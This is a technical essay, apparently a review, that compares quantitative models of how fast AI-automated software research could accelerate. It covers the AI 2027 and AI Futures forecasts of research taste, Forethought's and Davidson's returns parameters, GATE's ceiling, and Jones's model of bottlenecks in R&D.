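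These results may be too pessimistic about the start. A company could prepare for automation by setting aside far more computing power for experiments, or AI might make each experiment much more informative. If labour and computing power still had equal shares just after full automation, software would accelerate until AI labour had grown by a factor of (2r − 1)^(−1/ρ), where r is the starting value. With r at 1.2, this factor is about two for an elasticity of two-thirds and about four for an elasticity of 0.8. For acceleration to last until AI labour had grown tenfold, r would have to start above 2.1 with an elasticity of two-thirds, or above 1.4 with an elasticity of 0.8.

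Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion would last for more than an order of magnitude. Moderately complementary inputs would therefore be enough to support their doubt, even without a nearby ceiling or a low starting r. If the elasticity is two-thirds, their doubt also fits a large part of the range from which Forethought draws r.

A computing bottleneck slows software progress, whereas a ceiling eventually stops it. When labour's share has fallen to almost zero, research output stays nearly constant, as it would with a fixed staff. With β at 0.25, which Forethought's median inputs imply, each doubling of software then takes 19% longer than the one before. Near a ceiling, that percentage grows with each doubling. Buying more chips would speed progress up again during a bottleneck, but would do much less for software near a ceiling.

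### How well can thinking replace experiments?

The disagreement is largely about what happens far outside our experience. Economists can estimate an elasticity from modest changes in the ratio between two inputs, but full automation would change the ratio of researchers to chips by a factor of hundreds. An elasticity of two-thirds implies that no number of researchers, however well organised, could make progress more than 2.3 times faster with the chips a company already has. That limit would be reasonable if most ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, because researchers could then learn which ideas to keep only by running large tests. But it may seem far too low for a workforce that could check every experiment for errors in advance, stop unpromising runs early and learn more from old results.

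Companies' budgets offer one way to measure the elasticity. Suppose a company always chooses the cheapest mix of staff and computing power. The formula then implies:

spending on computing / spending on staff = constant × (price of computing / price of staff)^(1 − elasticity)

If companies respond to cheaper computing by spending a larger share of their budget on it, the elasticity is above 1, so the two are substitutes. If they spend a smaller share, the elasticity is below 1.

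The answer depends on what counts as a unit of computing, though. If computing gets ten times cheaper relative to staff and the ratio of computing spending to staff spending doubles, the elasticity is 1.3 when computing is counted in FLOP. But if useful experiments have to be about as big as the largest training runs, and those runs have grown a hundredfold over the same years, one useful experiment now costs ten times more relative to staff. The same doubling then gives an elasticity of 0.7. These figures are invented, but they show that the same spending data can give an elasticity above or below 1. A published elasticity is therefore of little use in a takeoff model unless the model counts experiments the same way.

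Forethought subtracts a small amount from r to account for fixed computing power, relying on the same idea about the size of useful experiments. That idea also makes an elasticity below 1 more likely, so a modeller who accepts this argument for the small deduction should be wary of combining it with an elasticity of 1.

Eth and Davidson's reply, that better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips, works for any elasticity. The formula has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output whatever the value of ρ. If the number of experiments a company can run grows as fast as its AI workforce, labour's share stays constant and the bottleneck doesn't tighten. The Full Takeoff Model rules this out by counting experiments in physical FLOP. In reality, better software probably does let a company run more experiments on the same chips, but their number grows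 more slowly than the AI workforce.

If the number of experiments grew half as fast as the workforce, a hundredfold increase in AI labour would come with ten times as many experiments. With an elasticity of two-thirds and equal shares at the start, research output would then rise about 23-fold, compared with 3.3-fold if the number of experiments stayed fixed. So the rate at which the computing power needed per experiment falls may matter more than the elasticity. Companies could measure this rate directly by recording how much computing power they need to test a typical idea.

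In 2023 Davidson thought experiments and long training runs might well slow progress after full automation, but he expected AI to go from human level to far beyond it within a year. His reasons included growth in the number of chips as well as faster software research, so this forecast doesn't depend on a software explosion with fixed computing power. In his central view, AI would already have been speeding up chip design and production for years.

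### Dividing work among millions of AI researchers

Davidson ranks the penalty for parallel research above software returns in his list of important inputs, and one of his examples shows why. Suppose a company uses a four-month training run of 10³² effective FLOP to produce AI that can do every cognitive task, then uses a tenth of that computing power to run AI researchers. If each researcher needs 10¹⁶ operations a second, the company could run 100 million of them. Davidson roughly estimates that doubling software would by then take 4 million years of human research. Dividing that by 100 million gives about two weeks, which he cautiously rounds up to a month.

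The division assumes that a hundred million researchers get a hundred million times as much done as one. To include the penalty, we need a human workforce for comparison. Davidson's figures imply about 2 million people, who would need two years to double software. The AI workforce is 50 times larger, but with λ at 0.6 it would make progress only about 10 times faster, so the doubling would take ten weeks. With λ at 0.3, it would take seven months.

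Neither value of λ allows for a point at which adding researchers stops helping. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this objection. Suppose researchers have to do a tenth of the work behind each improvement one step after another. Even an unlimited workforce could then finish at most ten times as fast. As the speedup approached that limit, the effective λ would fall towards zero, and r would fall with it, even with no ceiling on software and no shortage of chips.

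AI researchers could get around part of this limit by thinking faster. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person finishes ten dependent steps in the time a person takes for one. Davidson guesses that speed, motivation and the ability to work without rest would give AI researchers a one-off productivity advantage of about 60 times over people. But his model raises total research output to the power λ, so it discounts a gain from faster thinking as heavily as the same gain from extra copies. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* notes that the equation is broader than the name "parallelization penalty" suggests.

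A more careful model would apply λ to the number of AI researchers and treat their speed separately. It would also include a minimum time for experiments, because thinking faster does not shorten a training run that takes months on the available chips.

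## Letting capability raise research output: AI 2027 and its successor

Better research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, lets a company learn more from each training run without making the run shorter. In their forecast for *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the effects of taste by hand at a few milestones. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, released a successor model in December 2025 that calculates taste continuously as AI improves.

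### A century of research in a year

The *AI 2027* takeoff forecast begins with a superhuman coder. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has human researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stays fixed afterwards.

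| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone | Median calendar years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best coder's work in AI research | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of the best AI researcher's work | 25 | 19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best person | 250 | 95 | 0.16 |
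| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best person | 2,000 | | |

The four years in the first row combine several guesses about what the superhuman coder might lack. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow two years if it only needs new training exercises, and about five if those exercises take much more computing power or if the gap is a scientific problem.

During each step, the multiplier rises exponentially from one milestone's value to the next. If H is the human-only time and the multiplier goes from M₁ to M₂, the calendar time is:

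(H / M₁) × (1 − M₁/M₂) / ln(M₂/M₁)

For the 19-year step, this gives 0.76 × 0.9 / 2.3, or 0.3 years. At a constant multiplier of 25 the step would take 0.76 years, so AI's improvement during the step cuts the calendar time by more than half. Together, the three steps cover about 118 years of human research in roughly one year.

The 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, and even that is too narrow, because the simulation treats the multipliers as known. Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected slower progress, with a median of about half a year for the first step. Three of them gave a median of one year for the second.

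These calculations did not generate the story's dates. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but mainly set out the reasoning behind the scenario. The team made few changes to the story because changing its takeoff speed would have meant a lot of rewriting. Agreement between the story and the forecast is therefore no extra evidence for either.

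### Where the multipliers come from

A superhuman coder might make coding about 100 times faster. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because people would still choose the experiments and chips would still take time to run them. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed the size of each remaining gain.

| Effect of a superhuman coder | Multiplies research speed by |
|---|---|
| Giving the most urgent project more of the chips | 1.5 to 3 |
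| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less, by catching bugs and stopping failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Running more informative experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that all the copies share | 0.8 to 1 |

The first gain is the least obvious. If a company with human coders gave its best team all its chips instead of a fifth, the team might go only 1.5 times faster, because many chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With almost instant coding, it could go nearly five times faster. The log-scale midpoints of the five ranges multiply to 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5.

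Itemising the gains from a superhuman AI researcher in the same way gave a multiplier of 417, which they rejected as too high. They relied instead on two estimates that use surveys of AI researchers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland began one estimate by supposing that everyone at the company works 30 times faster, which leaves each person with a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thinking. They guessed from small, informal polls that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow research to 40% of its former pace, and they extrapolated this to 22% for a thirtyfold cut. Multiplying 30 by 22% gives a net speedup of about 7. (Their own formula gives 26% instead of 22%, which would make the speedup about 8.) They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, then roughly halved the result because the copies would think alike,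 which gave an overall speedup of 26.

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the factor of 2.5 by asking eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Because real companies already have some excellent researchers, they used the square root, 2.5. For research taste alone, the median answer was 3.25 times.

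The other estimate comes from interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined 30 copies of each colleague working 30 times as fast, and on average expected AI progress to speed up about fivefold. Doubling this to count only software progress, then multiplying by the same 2.5, gives about 25.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two estimates agreed, but both contain the 2.5, and the second leaves out the discount for copies that think alike, which would cut that estimate to about 12. The interviews also give reason to doubt itemised estimates. The same five people gave separate speed-ups for individual improvements, and these multiplied to 14, nearly three times their direct answer. If Kokotajlo and Lifland's list for the superhuman coder is inflated by as much, its multiplier should be 2 instead of 5.

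Beyond the human range, the multipliers depend almost entirely on taste. Each gap between a median and a best researcher raises the multiplier by a factor of 3.25. The superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best human, which gives a factor of about 10 and raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. A similar calculation for superintelligence gives a further factor of about 18 on top of this tenfold gain, but only if the jump is measured from the superintelligent researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced this factor to 8 because they expected returns to fall.

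The table's last multiplier, 2,000, is 250 times 8. People often object to figures this large by citing Amdahl's law, under which the tasks AI can't speed up limit the overall pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this holds only while researchers keep running the same experiments. An AI that runs experiments no faster than people do could still multiply progress by choosing ones from which the company learns several times as much.

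### Diminishing returns inside the human-only years

Diminishing returns enter the forecast only through its estimates of how long humans alone would take to reach each milestone, which is partly why those estimates grow from 4 years to 19 and then 95.

To get the 19, Kokotajlo and Lifland count all past research in years of work at the 2025 pace. They put the total at 10 years when AI matches a company's median researcher, and guess that people would need 5 more years to match its best. That raises the total by half, or 0.58 of a doubling, and they allow twice as many doublings for the next step. If Q is the total when the superhuman AI researcher arrives, the human-only time for the next step is:

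Q × (Q/10)² − Q

With Q at 15, the next step takes about 19 years. Because Q is cubed, small changes in the guess have large effects. The next step takes 2.3 years if matching the best researcher takes 1 year instead of 5, and 394 years if matching takes 25. Almost the whole published range for this step, 2.3 to 380 years, comes from that one guess.

We can work out r for each step by comparing the growth in the multiplier with the growth in total research. With a fixed human staff, the multiplier in the standard equation also doubles r times whenever total research time doubles, so we can compare these figures with Forethought's 1.2.

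| Step | Total research, in years | Rise in the multiplier | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher to superhuman AI researcher | 10 to 15 | 5 times | 4.0 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 15 to 34 | 10 times | 2.8 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 34 to 129 | 8 times | 1.6 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland report the figure of 4 and say in a footnote that r should fall over time. They hold it constant for simplicity, but their multipliers still imply a fall. Most of the first drop comes from valuing the gap between median and best at 5 for one step and 3.25 for the next. The second drop comes from their deliberate reductions for superintelligence. Because r never falls to 1, each doubling of the multiplier takes less time than the last until superintelligence.

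Kokotajlo and Lifland defend an r this high by arguing that efficiency data miss new abilities. Researchers can fairly easily measure how much less computing a new algorithm needs to match an old result, but it is much harder to measure how much an old algorithm would need to match a new one. They draw a comparison with the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Forethought doubles its r to allow for better capabilities, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think that isn't nearly enough. Their argument is a good reason to doubt the factor of 2, but it doesn't show what the factor should be.

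The forecast has no ceiling before superintelligence, and in the scenario the multiplier reaches a million by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that human research taste clusters near a maximum. They guess that a vastly larger human population would include someone about ten times better than today's best, and that other kinds of mind could go much further, improving at least a thousandfold just by choosing experiments better. They call this reasoning highly speculative. They also consider *GATE*'s default ceiling on software far too low.

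Lifland had already tried to represent taste more directly in early 2024. *Pseudocode for the model* describes his simulation, which contains 10,000 possible experiments of random value and length. A team with taste T draws T of them at random and runs the one with the most benefit for the work involved. If the experiments all take equally long and their values follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in natural logs, the best of 10 is typically worth 4.5 times the median experiment, the best of 100 about 12 times, and the best of 1,000 about 24 times. Each tenfold increase in T therefore multiplies the value of the best experiment by less than the one before. Kokotajlo and Lifland liked the approach but didn't have time to develop it, and the successor model makes a more generous assumption about taste.

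### How the successor model works

The AI Futures Model simulates coding, experiments and taste together. At each moment, it calculates effective compute by multiplying training compute by software efficiency, S. Effective compute determines how much coding AI can do and how good its taste is, which in turn determine research input, E:

E = T × X

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−β) × E

T is research taste, and X is experiment throughput, or roughly how much experimental work the company gets through. The second equation is the standard law of motion with λ at 1. The penalties for working in parallel are inside X:

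X = [α × C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α) × L^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ)

C is computing power for experiments, and L is coding labour, which humans and AI supply together. The default ρ is −0.155, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.87, so C and L are mild complements. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. By default the curve levels off at 105%, so it eventually passes 100%, at which point AI can do all coding tasks.

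How much extra coding labour speeds up research depends on α. AI Futures gives a 90% range of 2 to 201 times the present speed for research with unlimited coding labour. If we take 20, near the middle of that range on a log scale, α is 0.63. A hundredfold increase in coding labour then raises throughput 2.1 times, and a ten-thousandfold increase raises it 3.9 times. Cutting experiment compute tenfold lowers throughput to 38%, close to the 40% in the *AI 2027* forecast.

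Taste, by contrast, multiplies research input directly. If taste doubles, software progress immediately goes twice as fast, with no discount for scarce chips.

### Scaling taste from the human range

AI Futures assumes that taste among a company's researchers follows a lognormal distribution. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, which means they get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. The 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

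The model puts AI on the same scale and continues it past the best human. Each tenfold increase in effective compute moves AI up by a fixed number of standard deviations. AI Futures estimated that number from how quickly AI systems have passed through the human range on various other measures. Lifland's median parameters imply about 1.35 standard deviations per tenfold increase.

In this model, AI replaces every researcher whose research taste is worse than its own, and the company's overall taste is the average across the remaining researchers and the AIs that replaced the others. An AI with median taste raises that average by about 12%, because it replaces only the weaker half of the staff. An AI at the 99.9th percentile raises it to about 3.4 times its original level. AI's taste therefore contributes little until it approaches that of the best researchers, after which the average rises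 as fast as AI's taste.

### When taste alone can drive an explosion

After AI has replaced all human researchers, suppose that chips and coding labour stay constant and only taste improves. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With training compute fixed, taste is proportional to S^m, so:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(m − β)

Progress accelerates if m is larger than β. AI Futures calls this a taste-only singularity. It doesn't require any change in β.

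In Lifland's median case from December 2025, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. Each doubling of software raises the speed of progress by 19% through better taste and lowers it by 20% because ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes 4.7% longer than the last. Taste doubles once for about every four doublings of software, so each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before, or 21% longer.

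The higher values that Kokotajlo has given for how quickly taste rises and for the gap between median and top researchers produce the opposite case. If β stays at 0.315, they raise m to about 0.375, which makes each doubling of taste 11% shorter than the last. The table compares the two cases, assuming that the first doubling takes three months and ignoring any limit on taste. The last row uses 0.7, the ratio that AI Futures calculated for the *AI 2027* forecast's progress multiplier.

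| Case | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time to improve 16-fold | Time to improve 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 1.21 | 16 months | 6.7 years |
| Kokotajlo's higher taste values | 0.89 | 10 months | 19 months |
| *AI 2027* | 0.70 | 8 months | 10 months |

In the successor model, a superintelligent AI researcher has about 14 times the taste of the best human, so the 16-fold column roughly covers that increase. Whether m is above or below β makes only a moderate difference up to that point but matters far more afterwards.

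Other estimates make a taste-only singularity look less likely. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates a gain of around 1 standard deviation for each tenfold increase in effective compute, partly by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams that people also take. On AI Futures's taste scale, that puts m at 0.18, and each doubling of taste would take 64% longer than the last. With β at 0.315, the threshold for a taste-only singularity is about 1.7 standard deviations per tenfold increase. But exams, like most other measures on which both people and AI have been tested, are a poor guide to skill at choosing experiments.

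AI Futures moved in the opposite direction later in 2026. After an early look at P-Zero Research's tests of research taste, Lifland raised both of his taste estimates. With β unchanged, his m rises to 0.29, and each doubling of taste takes only 7% longer than the last. His colleague Brendan Halstead chose values that put m at about 0.36, which is above the threshold. The three forecasters' values of m fall on both sides of the threshold, even though they work from much the same evidence.

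### Limits on taste and software

AI Futures caps taste, so the exponential relationship is an approximation that works best near the human range. It reports that the limits slow progress somewhat but usually have little effect before superintelligence. The software equation has no ceiling, unlike those in *GATE* and Forethought's model. If taste reached its cap while chips and coding labour stayed constant, software would keep improving, but each doubling would take 24% longer than the last.

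The missing ceiling on software could matter a great deal. With m at 0.248, a thousandfold improvement in taste requires software to improve by 12 orders of magnitude, or less if companies also use more training compute. If *GATE*'s default ceiling of four orders of magnitude is right, better software could improve taste only about tenfold. A modeller who believes software has a nearby limit would need to add it to the equation, because the cap on taste doesn't impose that limit.

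### What drives the results

About 38% of the simulations with Lifland's December parameters have a taste-only singularity, and 17% accelerate at least as sharply as *AI 2027*. AI Futures attributes most of the difference from the older forecast to slower improvement in taste. Lifland's simulations give a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within one year of an Automated Coder (AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff) and a 43% chance that it arrives within three.

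Many runs without a taste-only singularity still reach superintelligence within a few years, because companies keep adding chips and AI keeps getting better at coding. Lifland himself puts the chance of superintelligence within three years at 60%. That is higher than in his simulations, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware research, chip production and the wider economy.

The length of takeoff depends most on how quickly taste rises with effective compute. Several other inputs can also stretch takeoff beyond six years, including AI's taste when it first automates coding, the value of top researchers compared with median ones, and how much research slows when experiments get less computing power. Few of these inputs have been measured directly.

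Earlier takeoffs also tend to be faster. When AI Futures looked only at simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% took off faster than *AI 2027*, about twice the share in the full set. This is partly because AI Futures built the model so that fast progress in coding and fast progress in research taste are likely to occur together. Kokotajlo has doubts about the link between early and fast takeoffs. He suggests that if automation comes late, companies will have so many chips that takeoff could be extremely fast.

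The model's default results depend on whose parameters its website uses. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the website switched from Lifland's parameters to Kokotajlo's. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It changed the takeoff forecasts only slightly, making Kokotajlo's a little faster. A later revision added the time companies need to train a new model before they can use better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

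### Criticisms and replies

The pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of *AI 2027* in 2025, mostly about the companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. titotal objected that *AI 2027* presents a short story as the product of rigorous modelling, when the model's structure has little empirical support. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer to the takeoff forecast that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they consider unavoidable given how little evidence there is.

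One of titotal's technical complaints was about how the model interpolates AI's speed-up of research between the present and the superhuman coder. AI Futures has since acknowledged a bug in that calculation. It also found a more basic mistake in the arrival forecast, which left out diminishing returns to software research. If AI doubled the pace of research, software in the old model improved twice as fast forever. Correcting how the model treats automation, including both problems, moved the predicted arrival about two years later.

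The takeoff forecast does include diminishing returns, but it fills in the values between its multipliers in a similar way. For the 19-year step, raising the multiplier in a straight line from 25 to 250 would cut the calendar time from 3.6 months to 2.3, a small change compared with the uncertainty in the 19-year estimate.

In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation organisation METR counts 33 parameters in the successor model and warns that a model this complex can be hard to understand and overly sensitive to its assumptions. His main example is the trend in time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete. Changing the assumption about how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

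Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and does not model research taste separately. It assumes that AI never fully automates research. Even so, AI does 99% of AI research and development by 2032 in the median case, and research output in 2035 is typically 300 to 3,000 times higher. Much of that growth comes from computing power. With labour's exponent at about 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, automating 99% of the work would by itself make progress only about 2.5 times faster.

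His model leaves out taste, so it can't show whether taste would cause an explosion. Kwa says takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient. The model is still useful for checking β, which Kwa puts between 0.3 and 1. Lifland's December value for m, 0.248, is below that range.

AI Futures replied that a few parameters matter much more than the rest and that users can switch off some of the model's features. It has also accepted much of the objection to time horizons. The revised model can instead predict when the Automated Coder will arrive using AI companies' revenue or how much AI speeds up coding, which Kwa had suggested would be easier to estimate. These options improve the forecast of when takeoff starts but do little to settle how taste changes afterward.

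Kwa also doubts that anyone can extrapolate taste so far beyond the human range. Under the model's rule, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would get about 50 times as much value from each experiment, and Kwa has no idea whether that is true. AI Futures points to a survey of 12 people in which an extra standard deviation was worth about the same near the top of the human range as in the middle. This supports using the rule to compare human researchers, but it is very weak evidence about a range that no human has reached.

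Kwa also objects that averaging researchers' taste may understate the influence of the best ones, since a few of them can set the direction for a whole company. If so, the company already benefits from excellent taste, and AI that matches its best researchers would add less than the model assumes. AI Futures considered other ways of combining people's taste but ran out of time, and says a faithful version would have to track how much computing power each researcher controls.

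Some commenters question whether taste rises with effective compute at all. They argue that researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that this knowledge goes out of date as the field moves on. An AI could absorb every textbook and research log once, but after that it would depend on new results, and a shortage of chips limits how many experiments can be run. In the model's terms, m would fall as software became less like what the AI had learned from, and progress could slow even if m started above β. An AI could offset this by learning more from each result. The speed at which taste goes out of date and the number of experiments needed to restore it may therefore matter as much as the slope that AI Futures now estimates.

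## Comparing the four models in one equation

AI Futures gives research taste a term of its own, while Forethought counts better capabilities as part of r. To see how far the two approaches really differ, suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The number of AI researchers then grows in proportion to software efficiency, S. Suppose also that the quality of each one grows as S^m, where quality means how many of the original AI researchers it is worth. Research input is proportional to S^(1 + m), and the standard law of motion becomes:

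growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ(1 + m) − β)

The power on the right is the acceleration exponent, the number of times the growth rate of software doubles each time software doubles. If it is +0.1, each doubling of software takes about 7% less time than the one before, and if it is −0.1, about 7% more.

### When better researchers amount to a higher r

If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.4, then r is 0.75. With these values, if quality never improves, the exponent is −0.1 and progress slows down. If m is 0.5, the exponent is +0.05 and progress speeds up. A model with the same β, a λ of 0.45 and no improvement in quality has an r of 1.125, but its exponent is also +0.05 and it produces exactly the same curve.

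A constant m therefore only multiplies r by 1 + m, so progress accelerates if m is above 1/r − 1. That threshold is 0.25 when r is 0.8 and 1 when r is 0.5. Someone who sees only a chart of software over time can't tell whether AI researchers are getting better or returns were higher all along.

Records of human research can be used to estimate λ and β but not m, because human researchers didn't get better at research when their image classifiers became more efficient. Estimating m means testing how much better AI gets at research as software improves. After full automation, a company could also separate m from λ and β by experiment. If it doubled the number of AI researchers and left the software alone, progress would speed up by 23% in the first example above and 37% in the second.

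Returns improve over time only if m grows with S. Something similar happens before full automation in two of the models. In the AI Futures Model, AI's taste barely affects the company's average until it approaches that of the best researchers, so the effective m climbs from near zero to its full value. In Davidson's compute-centric framework, the share of research tasks that AI does keeps rising, which has a similar effect. Both increases end once AI has taken over the research, and m doesn't rise after that point in the other two models either.

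Forethought's doubling of r from 1.4 to 2.8 is the case where m equals 1, since each doubling of training efficiency then counts as two doublings in the number of AI copies. The two conversion rates Forethought considered, 1.7 and 2.5, correspond to m values of 0.7 and 1.5. The doubling applies only to the starting value of r, which then only falls, even as AI becomes more capable. In the median run, m would have to grow from 1 to about 2.3 by the halfway point to keep progress from slowing there.

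The 1 in "1 + m" may also be too high. Forethought cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that a million times as much effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Copies and speed together give 4,000 times as much labour, which is roughly S^0.6. To justify the same factor of two, greater capability would have to contribute 1.4 doublings for each doubling of software, instead of 1.

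### Translating each model

| Model | What raises the exponent | What lowers it | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-centric framework | AI doing more of the research tasks | Scarce experiments, nearby ceiling | λ |
| *GATE* | Research spending growing faster relative to software | Nearby ceiling | λ and φ |
| Forethought | Nothing after the start | Nearby ceiling | p and computing power |
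| AI Futures Model | Taste rising faster with effective compute | Cap on taste, coding labour adding less | β |

Putting numbers on these requires a conversion for each model.

In Forethought's model, the exponent is p × (1 − 1/r). The median p is 0.3, and r falls in a straight line from 1.2 to zero.

*GATE* measures research input in money, so comparing it with the other models requires an extra assumption. If research spending rose in proportion to software, the exponent would be λ − φ − 1/(ln Smax − ln S). Epoch AI's defaults are 0.14 for λ, 0.112 for φ and 10,000 for the ceiling, Smax.

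The compute-centric framework gives λ × (w − 1/r), where w is AI's weight in research. At full automation, w is 1 if experiments never hold research back. Davidson's r is 1.25. Since past data determine only the ratio of λ to β, the calculation uses Forethought's λ of 0.6. It also uses Forethought's straight-line fall in r in place of the framework's own rule for lowering returns near the ceiling. Human labour is held constant here, although in the full model it follows a path set in advance, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*.

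In the AI Futures Model, λ is 1 and extra copies matter only through coding, so the exponent from taste alone is m − β. Lifland's December 2025 values for m and β are 0.248 and 0.315. The model has no ceiling on software, so the exponent stays constant until taste reaches its cap.

The table shows the exponent as software covers more of the logarithmic distance to each model's ceiling.

| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
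|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-centric framework, fully automated | +0.12 | −0.04 | −0.36 | −1.32 |
| *GATE*, if spending rose in step with software | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.41 |
| Forethought, median inputs | +0.05 | −0.03 | −0.20 | −0.70 |
| AI Futures Model, taste only (no ceiling) | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

At the start, the four exponents lie within 0.2 of one another, some above zero and some below. The uncertainty in any one of them is larger than that. Forethought's range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, gives exponents from −0.45 to +0.22 even with p fixed at 0.3. The large differences appear later and come from each modeller's choice of formula, and there are no data to decide between the formulas.

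Each row also depends on a factor that the table leaves out. In the compute-centric framework, that factor is the share of research tasks AI does. With experiments ignored, the simple version of Davidson's formula gives an exponent of −0.18 when AI does half the tasks, −0.03 when it does three-quarters and +0.12 when it does all of them. If experiments had a weight of one half, as Forethought assumes, the exponent would be −0.18 even at full automation.

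The *GATE* row omits how fast research spending grows. In the full model, spending can grow faster than software, so a negative exponent in this row doesn't mean that software progress slows down. The exponent is also sensitive to which published value of φ the modeller uses. With 0.32, the value in the technical paper, it starts at −0.29.

The AI Futures row leaves out coding. Suppose AI coding labour has already grown 10,000-fold and keeps growing in step with software. If unlimited coding labour would make research 20 times faster than it is now, which is near the middle of AI Futures's range, coding adds about 0.11 to the exponent and brings the total to +0.05. This contribution shrinks as coding labour grows and experiments become the scarcer input. After coding labour grows by roughly another four orders of magnitude, the total falls below zero again. A run without a taste-only singularity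 can therefore still accelerate for a while on a fixed stock of chips.

The choice of forecaster matters as much. Lifland's later m of 0.29 gives an exponent of about −0.03, and Halstead's 0.36 gives about +0.05. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes newer ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, but they don't affect this row because they change neither m nor β.

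### When AI changes what a research budget buys

The four models mostly assume how strongly AI's improvement feeds into research. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) derives it for any field, from drug design to software, by modelling an organisation that divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress. What the budget buys depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. The exponent for ideas getting harder to find stays fixed.

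For small improvements, making machines 1% more productive speeds up research by 1% times the machines' share of research spending. US and OECD figures put the share of everything except labour at about a third, so a 1% improvement would speed up research by about a third of a percent. Jones points out that this share includes buildings and materials, which AI can't replace, so the figure for AI is lower.

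Automating more tasks raises machines' share of spending, but making machines better at tasks they already do lowers it, because the organisation moves its money to the tasks that still hold it back. With bottlenecks as strong as Jones considers typical, a hundredfold improvement in machines would cut their share from a third to about 5%, and further improvements would then hardly matter.

That typical strength is a substitution parameter of −1, or an elasticity of substitution of one half. It is the median across hundreds of scientific and technical fields in an earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They estimated it from differences among the people on research teams, so applying it to machines is an extrapolation. Jones also argues that a computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by nearly as much.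 This is good evidence that a huge gain on a narrow set of tasks does little to speed up a field, but much weaker evidence about AI that could do most of the tasks.

The next table gives the largest speed-up in each case if machines start with a third of spending and half of the tasks.

| Change in AI | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|
| Unlimited productivity at half of the machines' present tasks | 1.44 times |
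| Unlimited productivity at all of the machines' present tasks | 2.25 times |
| Machines take over every human task but are no more productive than now | 2.25 times |
| Unlimited productivity, and machines take over a quarter of human tasks | 4 times |
| Unlimited productivity, and machines take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up is impossible until machines, however intelligent, have taken over about half of the human tasks. If they have taken over 60% of the tasks, they would need to be about 100 times as productive as now, and at 80% only about ten times. Jones concludes that how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

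Jones treats AI's improvement as coming from outside the field, so the paper contains no feedback loop. Assuming that machine productivity rises in proportion to software would add one. The acceleration exponent would then be λ × (machine share of spending) − β, and progress would accelerate only if the share were above 1/r, which is one half when r is 2 and one third when r is 3.

The condition matches the one for Davidson's framework, but a company could check this one against its own budget. It would have to count only spending on AI that does research. Computing power for experiments is also a machine cost, but better software doesn't automatically make it more productive, so including it would overstate the feedback. The company would also have to price its own chips realistically.

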